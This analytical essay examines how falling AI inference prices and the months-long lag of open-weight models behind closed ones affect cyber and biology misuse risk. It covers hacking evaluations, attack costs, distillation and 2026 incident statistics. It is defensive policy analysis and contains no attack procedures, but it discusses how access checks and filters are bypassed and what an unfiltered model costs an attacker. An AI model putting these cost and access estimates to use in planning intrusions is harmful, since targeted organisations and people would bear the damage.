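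Shrinking profit margins alone could hardly produce a threefold fall every year. A company that keeps 80% of its price as profit can cut the price threefold by accepting 40%, and at most fivefold before it sells at a loss. Epoch's figures imply that a new level of performance gets roughly 350 times cheaper in its first two years, so most of that fall must have another cause, unless the first sellers take almost the whole price as profit. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the cause matters for forecasts because competition stops lowering prices once they reach the competitive level, while technical progress can continue.

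Who benefits also depends on why prices fall. Any price cut helps people who use a closed model through its developer's service. Those who run downloaded weights on rented chips benefit from better chips and better open models, but not from a cut in OpenAI's profit margin. A margin cut doesn't help an outsider build a model either. For actors whom no provider can monitor, the open-weight rate of about 4.6-fold a year is a better guide than 13-fold. At that rate, the cost of a $100,000 task takes three years to fall to $1,000, instead of 1.8 years.

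### Subsidies and the cost of checking

Subsidies seem unlikely to explain most of the fall in prices. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr suggested adding AI companies' losses back into their prices, and predicted that the curve would then be much flatter. But a subsidy that lowers prices by the same proportion every year doesn't change the rate at which they fall, so only a growing subsidy makes the fall look faster. If prices covered all costs in 2021 and only half of them in 2026, correcting for this would reduce Epoch's rate from 13-fold to about 11-fold a year. Losses also include spending on research and on training future models, which is not part of the cost of answering today's questions. Subsidies may matter more for individual, very cheap models, and a company can withdraw them.

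Another reader, who signs as Mira, objected that real work requires retries, software to run the agent, automatic checks and a person to approve the result. Mira expects the price of work that people can trust to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. This is a stronger objection, because part of the cost is people's time. A simple formula shows the effect:

cost per success = (m + v) / p

Here m is the cost of running the model for one attempt, v is the cost of checking that attempt, and p is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose an attempt costs $100 to run and $20 to check, and one in ten succeeds. Each success then costs $1,200. If the cost of running the model falls 13-fold and nothing else changes, each success costs $277, a fall of only 4.3-fold. Further cuts in the running cost can't bring this below $200, because checking ten attempts costs that much.

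Retries by themselves do not slow the trend, because at a constant success rate they multiply the cost by the same factor each year. If newer models succeed more often, the cost per success falls faster than the cost per attempt. In the example, doubling the success rate would turn the 4.3-fold fall into an 8.7-fold one.

Whether the objection applies to misuse therefore depends largely on v. An attacker can often check a software exploit automatically against a copy of the target, so the price of such attacks could fall nearly as fast as the price of the model. Someone trying to make a pathogen would have to check the model's advice in a laboratory, which costs far more than tokens and can expose or injure them. A business is somewhere in between, since it can check some work automatically, but an error it misses may be expensive.

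Roodman and Bye therefore seem right to caution that their numbers "should not be read as exact". The 13-fold figure is good evidence about the price of short answers that a program can mark, reasonable evidence about attacks that a program can check, and weak evidence about work that needs people or equipment.

### A measurement for dangerous tasks

Researchers could settle this by measuring the lowest cost of a successful result on one kind of dangerous task, and repeating the measurement every few months with all the models then available. Epoch's Firefox test provides one such measurement, about $1,000 per working exploit with GLM 5.3 in November 2026. Repeating the test with newer and cheaper models would show how fast the cost falls.

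The testers would need new software flaws each time, because later models may have learned about the old ones from published fixes. The new flaws might be easier or harder than the old ones, so the testers should also run an earlier model on them to measure the difference in difficulty. They would have to count failed attempts and the hours people spend, and record token use during each test. Zhu could not price completed tasks because Zhu lacked such monthly records, and Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish costs along with scores.

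Separate price series for closed models and for open-weight models on rented chips would help. If the closed price fell much faster, profit margins or subsidies would be a likely reason. The open-weight series would show what an attacker could do without a provider's permission. Costs in biology would remain harder to measure, because nobody should run the whole task and tests of single steps can show only part of the cost.

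Tasks that are still expensive are the most useful to follow. A task that costs $100,000 today would cost about $590 in two years if its price fell 13-fold a year, as costs did on Epoch's benchmarks, and about $36,000 if it fell at the rate of Zhu's index.

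## How long does a new capability stay with a few developers?

An attacker who can pay for a task still needs a model that can do it and won't refuse. During 2026 the best open-weight models were mostly two to eight months behind the best closed models on sale, depending on the subject and how researchers measured the lag. Falling prices do little to shorten that lag, but they greatly increase how much people can do with a capability once an open-weight model has it.

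### Five ways to get a capability

The easiest way to get a new capability is to buy access from the developer. A lower price immediately gives the buyer more work per dollar, but the developer can still turn customers away. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. A lower price doesn't help a criminal who fails that check, though a false identity might. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of "transfer stations", proxies that pass requests to American models and make those requests hard to trace. The customers they describe are Chinese AI companies, but criminals could presumably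 use the same proxies.

Anyone can download open weights from the day a developer publishes them. Lower running prices don't make that day come sooner, but they let more people run the model afterwards. Some of these models refuse few dangerous requests even before anyone removes their safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model in Epoch's Firefox test, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

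A developer can also distil a stronger model, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. Cheaper tokens make those answers cheaper to collect, but the cost is already small for a company. At $25 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $25,000. Copying the newest capability requires answers from the newest models, the only kind that has been getting more expensive to run. Cheaper tokens therefore mostly help small teams copy abilities that the leading developers had a year or two ago.

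Falling prices don't make a model's weights easier to steal. A thief still has to run the stolen model, so cheaper chips make the theft more useful. But much of the fall in the price of using AI comes from newer, smaller models replacing older ones, and that doesn't make the stolen model cheaper to run.

An actor who trains a model from scratch depends on a separate trend, the fall in training costs. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Its earlier review, *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), put the annual fall at threefold.

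Cheaper inference does lower the cost of one part of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Each attempt is a piece of inference. Two of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026 owe their gains to the later stages of training, in which reinforcement learning plays a large part. According to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came after pre-training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is likewise the existing Kimi K3 with much more compute spent on post-training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Anything that makes a model cheaper to run probably makes upgrades like these cheaper too.

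### How far behind open-weight models are

The best-measured route is downloading weights. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the lag using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the time since that date, and it averaged four months.

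"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. The researchers resampled the benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Epoch AI says the average lag would be six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier. Both scores are uncertain by several points and their ranges overlap heavily, so K2.6 has probably caught up under the generous rule but hasn't under the strict one.

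The gap between the best open and closed models averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. That is closer to the strict figure than to the generous one.

The lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities comes from a separate Epoch index. Stewart reports that the leading open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, scored 160. That falls between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 in April. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

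The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, each checking a specific hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

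In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

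Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which means that at any given date closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the best closed model managed 12-hour tasks, the best open one would manage tasks of about seven hours.

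| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General index, ties count as catching up | 4 months, average for January–May 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General index, higher score required | 6 months, same period |
| Stewart | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months, in October 2026 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months at release |
| AISI | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months at release |
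| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General index, Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December 2026 |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months, from a fitted trend |

### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the disagreement arises only because researchers measure the lag on different dates. A given model's lag grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 in a month without changing. Epoch's cyber figure, for October, includes nearly two months of this growth. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back its weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When the weights came out, GPT-5.4 was less than six months old and GPT-5.5 was about four months old.

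The lag at release is more useful for planning defences because it measures how soon an open-weight model can follow the leading models. The average lag over all days better describes what is usually available.

The lag also differs between subjects. In tests by CAISI (2026), GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old closed model overall but a four-month-old one in cybersecurity. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately removed hacking-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro, which then scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber benchmark, against 90.5% for a version trained with that data. K3.1 Pro has the shortest general lag in the table, but that figure is a poor guide to its lag in hacking. Since anyone can train the published weights further, a skilled team could perhaps restore some of the missing ability.

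Longer tasks tend to show longer lags, as in AISI's two tests. AISI treats its network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. Other results fit the same pattern. 4o4 AI, summarising a study of the length of hacking tasks that models can finish, gives a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5. When Epoch tried models on work from its own office, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, which closed models handled best.

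Benchmark scores may overstate the abilities of open-weight models more generally. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier, twice the average lag Epoch found for roughly the same period.

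Researchers disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's cybersecurity results suggest it is. In Mozilla's fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones, which would close the gap in about eleven months if both trends continued. But Epoch's general lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and was slightly longer in 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) suggest that these results could be reconciled if the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading company finds a new method, such as reasoning, and closing as others work out how to copy it. By their measurements, open models have taken half as long to catch up in each new cycle, but three cycles are weak evidence for a forecast.

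All these figures leave out the time when a company has a model but hasn't announced it. Raschka and Epoch both warn that leading companies may reach a score privately long before they release anything. The true lag, from when the first developer has a capability to when anyone can download it, is the measured lag plus this private period.

### What runs on a single graphics card

The largest open-weight models need a server with several expensive chips. An attacker can rent one, but the cloud company then has a record of the customer and may ask questions. Running a model on a gaming computer creates no such record.

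In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that could run on one consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A copy of the study on Longterm Wiki gives the lag as 6 to 12 months for models of up to 40 billion parameters running on an Nvidia card that cost under $2,500. Epoch compared the models on two knowledge tests, a combined index, and a website where users vote for the better answer. It cautioned that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Epoch still concluded that any frontier capability will probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year.

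The newest comparable figures measure the gap in index points rather than months. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model of any size scored 3 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The best model that could fit on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that could run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. That single processor may be a data-centre chip that costs far more than a gaming card. These figures don't show whether the 2025 estimate still holds, but they do show that people limited to one chip give up much more ability than people who can rent a server.

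The leading open models are now far too big for a gaming card. Published sizes for the recent GLM models differ, but the lowest figure for GLM-5.3 is 320 billion parameters, eight times the limit that Epoch used. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion. At half a byte per parameter, which is about as far as engineers usually compress them, GLM-5.3 needs 160 gigabytes of memory and K3.1 Pro about 1,500. A high-end gaming card has around 32. Someone with one card must therefore wait until somebody fits the same ability into a much smaller model, usually by distillation. That model could be at most a fifth the size of GLM-5.3, or about a fiftieth the size of K3.1 Pro.

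### From Mythos Preview to open weights

Claude Mythos Preview, which later found the attack on HAWK, is a good test of how long a developer can keep a dangerous capability to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic judged it too good at hacking for general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Two months later, an Epoch AI review found that its ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although its advantage in finding them was less clear.

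OpenAI nearly matched Anthropic that same month, when it put GPT-5.5 on sale. The model scored 162 on Epoch's cyber index, against 165 for Mythos Preview, and AISI counted both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. PulseAugur's *Z.ai releases open-weight GLM-5.2 coding model amid government clampdown* mentions an unconfirmed report that the US government took Fable 5 offline that month, so access may have been interrupted. Paying customers could therefore use a model of this class after about two months, but with filters on the most dangerous uses.

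The open-weight models followed in stages. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June and performed like closed models from before the April jump. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. According to DW, it rivalled Fable 5 on key general benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, but it was much weaker at hacking. The governments' joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

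One of K3's ten attempts at the network attack succeeded from start to finish, and its safeguards blocked none of the attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real network would usually be harder to attack. Even so, only four publicly released closed models had completed the attack before K3.

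GLM-5.3 came closer to the April models. Z.ai reports that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, and that this ability grew faster than the company expected. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 scored 2 points below GPT-5.5, which had been released about four months earlier, and 5 points below Mythos Preview. In late October, more than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no open-weight model had matched its score on that index.

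With the restriction in place, it therefore seems to have taken at least half a year before people could get equally strong hacking ability with no filter, although part of that delay was the normal lag of open models. A second company had nearly the same ability much sooner. The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Raschka measures Amazon Ergo against Fable 5 and gets 175 days. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5 in April, Ergo was closer to eight months behind the first model at that level, and further behind if Anthropic had Mythos for some time before announcing it.

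A few companies' choices can lengthen this kind of lag. Z.ai's two-week delay added perhaps a tenth to a lag of four or five months. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, but it can do that and still release models close behind the frontier. In October, China's government proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. If the final rules covered open weights, they could matter more than anything the American companies do, since most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

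### How much distillation explains

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). One paper from 2024 shows that a useful experiment needs little material. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Once a team has paid for such answers, it can reuse them without querying the original model again, which suits developers with few chips.

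In September 2026 the three US agencies accused six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, of distilling American companies' models on an industrial scale. They say the six extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, often breaking the American companies' terms of use. They also say distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy. The advisory says that Moonshot used significant Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot worked very quickly, because it announced K3 about five weeks after Fable 5's general release.

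K3's weakness at hacking fits this account. A company that distils a filtered model gets only the answers the filter lets through, and Fable 5's safeguards may have withheld most of what K3 needed to learn. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, but if it is, filters slow the spread of the filtered ability to other models as well as protect against direct misuse.

The advisory has at least one inconsistency in its dates. It says that DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. The error doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

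Chinese officials had already answered a similar complaint at talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

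Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for powerful chips.

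The history of the lag suggests that distillation is one factor among several. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best closed models when it came out in 2024. That was before the campaigns the agencies describe, and Meta is an American company with plenty of chips. A developer can evidently get that close without distilling on the scale the agencies allege.

Distillation may explain how companies with far fewer chips than Meta keep up. Epoch's index puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, roughly level with GPT-5 from the previous August, and Epoch estimates that K2.5 took about an eleventh as much compute to train. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, general progress over those months would account for only a 2.3-fold saving, leaving a nearly fivefold difference. Distillation could explain the rest, but so could skilled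 engineering. DeepSeek's V3 was better than Llama 3 with a tenth of the compute, and Epoch attributed this to improvements in the model's design, although the US agencies would say that distillation helped V3 too. Part of the difference could also be an error, because Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

American developers that presumably respect the terms of use offer another rough comparison. Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Distillation probably accounts for only part of this gap of nearly four months, because the two companies also differ in other ways.

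The agencies recommend that AI companies watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. These measures might lengthen the lag by weeks or months but, judging by the example of Llama, would not restore a lead of years. Distillers could also still use the answers they had already collected.

### When the lag matters more than the price

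The lag determines when people can first use a capability without the developer's filters, and the price determines how many of them can then afford it. Adding the lag to the formula for how long a price takes to reach a budget B gives a rough total wait T, counted from the day the first developer has the capability:

T = L + ln(C/B) / ln(r)

where L is the lag, C is now the task's cost with the first open-weight model that can do it, and r is again the yearly fall in that cost. If C is already below B, the second term drops out and the wait is simply L.

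Many hacking tasks are already affordable to a great many people. AISI estimated that one full run at its simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a model cost as much per run as GLM-5.2 and succeeded as often as Kimi K3, one time in ten, a completed attack would cost about $460 on average. For people who can already pay that, a further fall in price wouldn't bring access any sooner, but each extra month that the capability stays with a few developers would add a month of safety.

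Expensive tasks are different because their cost can take longer to fall than open-weight models take to catch up. Suppose an open-weight model could do work like the HAWK attack seven months after Mythos Preview, for $50,000, half the price. If the cost then fell 4.6-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for open models on science questions, it would take another 2.6 years to reach $1,000. The total wait would be a little over three years, and doubling the seven-month lag would add less than a fifth to it.

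A capability may also get cheaper when it reaches open-weight models. On the hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, which came out about four months later. That is a 2.5-fold fall, equivalent to roughly 13-fold a year. The match with Epoch's average is a coincidence, as the same calculation gives a fall of nearly 10,000-fold a year for Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months apart and cost $12.50 and $0.28 per task. Both comparisons start from an expensive model, and AISI used advertised prices that may not match the real cost of computing. Still, they show that the first unfiltered model at a given level need not cost more than the filtered one it matches.

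Prices can also rise. DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August 2026, which Mozilla calls the first increase in an open model's list price. Other companies can host the same weights, which limits such increases. Even after a 4.6-fold increase, a $1.19 run would cost under $6.

After the lag ends, a lower price mainly increases the volume of misuse. With $10,000, an attacker could make about 220 runs at GLM-5.2's price, and about 1,000 a year later if the cost fell 4.6-fold. During the lag, a lower price mostly benefits people who pass the developer's checks. A hospital or software company with access to the stronger closed model can search more of its code for the same money, if it starts before an equivalent model's weights are public.

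## Has cheaper capability led to more harm?

By late 2026 attackers were using AI more, and several counts of cyberattacks had risen, but nobody has shown that the falling price of AI caused the rise. The statistics cover different victims and different months, and some show increases while others show decreases. None includes what attackers paid for computing.

### Polls and incident counts

Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos surveyed US adults about cyber incidents in June 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and again in September. Edelman reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*. A strength of this result is that it does not depend on what companies choose to disclose.

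But polls detect only fairly large changes. Another Epoch and Ipsos poll, from October, had 2,015 respondents, according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026). If the two cyber polls were about as large and 10% of people reported an incident in June, the 95% margin of error on the change between the polls would be about 1.9 percentage points, or somewhat more after weighting. The true share would have to rise to nearly 13% for the polls to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. One percentage point of US adults is more than 2.5 million people, so millions of extra victims could have gone undetected.

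Official reports of data breaches fell in the first half of 2026, but a different count rose. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US nonprofit, found 5,429 reports, 16% fewer than a year earlier, covering 1,969 separate breaches, about 10% fewer (cited in Stevenson, 2026, *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*). Only 21 states publish the reports they receive. The Identity Theft Resource Center found an increase over the same period, according to International Business Times' *AI Is Getting Consistently Better At Hacking. Data Breach Notices Are Climbing* (2026).

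Totals of people affected are even less reliable. Nearly 80% of the 343 million exposures in the Clearinghouse's report came from one attack on Canvas, an education platform. The attackers claimed that it affected 275 million people, but public filings confirm about 18,400.

The evidence of an increase is better for ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. The insurer Travelers found a rise in the number of organisations named on criminals' leak sites, and the security company Forescout found a rise in the number of attacks. Leak sites mostly list victims who refused to pay, so the Travelers figure would also rise if more victims refused.

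Marsh, an insurance broker, saw the steepest rise. Its clients reported 48 incidents in the last two weeks of May and 105 in the last two weeks of October, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Two such short periods are not enough to establish a trend. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large if incidents were independent, but one breach at a shared supplier can hit many clients in the same week. A Marsh executive attributed "a significant number" of the incidents to AI and said organizations were taking longer to contain attacks.

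| Measure | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| US adults facing incidents (Epoch and Ipsos) | June and September 2026 | No detectable rise |
| Official breach reports (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse) | First halves of 2025 and 2026 | Down 16% |
| Ransomware attacks (Forescout) | First halves of 2025 and 2026 | Up 25%, to 4,544 |
| Victims named on leak sites (Travelers) | First nine months of 2025 and 2026 | Up about 40%, to 7,561 |
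| Incidents among clients (Marsh) | Two weeks in May and two in October 2026 | Up 119%, to 105 |

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The poll and the official reports mostly cover the months before October, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks starting in September.

A more dramatic claim that circulated in November 2026 deserves no weight. It was that annual cyber incidents had risen from 3,500 to almost 10,000 in six months. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) took the figures from a post on X, which credited a "Rand Group". Neither the article nor the post names a report or explains what counts as an incident. The telephone company Verizon analysed more than 31,000 incidents for its 2026 breach report alone, so 3,500 cannot be a worldwide total.

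### Attacks in which AI took part

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public record of cyberattacks, lists 289 since 2023 in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. It separates attacks in which AI only assisted a person, for example by faking a voice, from those in which AI carried out part of the attack itself.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
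|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

These are counts of published reports, so they rise when companies and journalists look harder. The site lists AI use as confirmed in 146 of the 289 attacks, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. The growing share in the last column is more informative than the totals because a general increase in reporting would not change it. The share could still be too high if publishers prefer stories about autonomous attacks.

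The true number of attacks involving AI is probably far higher. If the share reported in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* holds for the victims Travelers counted, AI was linked to over 6,000 ransomware attacks in nine months. But a "link" could mean as little as a better-written email, and many of those attacks would have happened without AI.

The NCSC comes closest to linking attacks to price. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors have been attacked by AI agents running on hacking frameworks, programs that security testers originally built to probe systems with the owner's permission. The agency says the frameworks make attacks faster and cheaper, largely because they are widely available and attackers combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".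 One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

That explanation includes both availability and price, and the timing does not clearly distinguish between them. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, just before the rise the NCSC describes. DeepSeek, one of the cheapest suppliers, also raised its prices in August. If anything, this fits the arrival of a capable open model better than a fall in cost, but a new framework could explain the rise equally well.

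### Disclosed flaws and exploited flaws

Researchers and software makers publish newly found security flaws in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 109,348 new entries in 2026 up to 5 December, compared with about 47,800 in all of 2025. The monthly total rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November. Even forecasters who had noticed the surge underestimated it. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cites a mid-year projection of roughly 66,000 for the whole year, which the count passed in September.

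Disclosures are a poor measure of harm, because people who report a flaw usually want it fixed. Some of the increase also comes from changes in reporting and from more people looking for flaws. But reports of serious flaws have also risen. Epoch AI counted about 2,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in July across 21 major software makers and open-source projects, roughly five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

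Exploited flaws are closer to harm. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to the security firm VulnCheck. A steady share sounds reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws is the share multiplied by the total:

2025: 0.014 × 47,800 ≈ 670

2026, to 5 December: 0.014 × 109,300 ≈ 1,530

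So attackers would have exploited about 2.3 times as many flaws in 2026 as in 2025. If the number had stayed the same, the share would have dropped to about 0.6%. The 2026 number may still grow, since attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

A narrower official list shows a smaller rise. Stevenson found that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had added 246 flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities by the end of September, compared with 245 in all of 2025. At that pace, the full-year total would be about a third higher than in 2025. Disclosures over the same nine months doubled from a year earlier, so exploitation, as measured by this list, grew more slowly than discovery.

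Exploitation was also rising before the 2026 models existed. The security company Rapid7 (2026) confirmed attacks on 71 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2024 and 146 in 2025. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list fell from 8.5 days to 5. So some of the 2026 increase would probably have happened anyway. The number of exploited flaws also does not measure the number of victims, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

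### What an attacker needs besides a cheap model

Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyberattacks have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease that shortage.

Two tests at the research institute RAND support the point about skill. In the first, people attempted hacking challenges with help from 2025 models. The help made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, running models available in April 2026, and it solved each one in under an hour with little guidance (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). Real attacks are harder, because practice challenges have known solutions and no defenders,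 but the lack of skill that stopped the human participants was largely no longer an obstacle to solving these challenges.

That change came from better models, and it can save an attacker more than later price cuts can. At an assumed $100 an hour, an expert's 20 hours on AISI's simulated network attack would cost $2,000, compared with roughly $460 for an open-weight model. Replacing the expert would save about $1,540, while later price cuts could save at most the remaining $460.

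An attacker also needs software that lets the model carry out many steps in a row. Anthropic expects this software to become the main difference between its most dangerous users and the rest as AI hacking techniques become common. The frameworks the NCSC describes reduce this obstacle too, because attackers no longer have to build their own.

In 43.9% of the incidents Rapid7 handled in 2025, attackers got in through valid accounts without multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity. In Verizon's broader data, software flaws began 31% of breaches and stolen credentials 13%, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). AI can help with both routes, but an attacker who already has a working password needs little computing power.

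After a break-in, a criminal still has to make money from it. That can mean negotiating a ransom, trusting accomplices, and moving the payment through accounts that investigators cannot easily trace. Every extra victim also gives the police more evidence. Servers and stolen logins cost money too. Suppose expenses other than the model come to $5,000 per attack and the model costs $460. A 13-fold fall in the model's price would cut the total by about 8%, from $5,460 to about $5,035.

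The price of AI should matter more for attacks that need little else, such as searching thousands of small businesses for an unprotected system. An attempt that earns $100 on average is not worth making if it costs $460, but may be if it costs $35. Cheaper models should therefore lead attackers to target more victims, and smaller ones. States are limited less by money than by a lack of skilled people and suitable targets, because they don't need to turn access into cash and their hackers seldom fear arrest at home.

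### What defenders gain, and why repairs lag

Defenders can buy the same cheaper searches, and they have some advantages. A software maker has its own source code and can test openly. When it fixes a flaw, every machine that installs the update is protected from all attackers who would have used it. Much of the surge in disclosures comes from defenders' searches. By 22 May, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, many of them not yet public.

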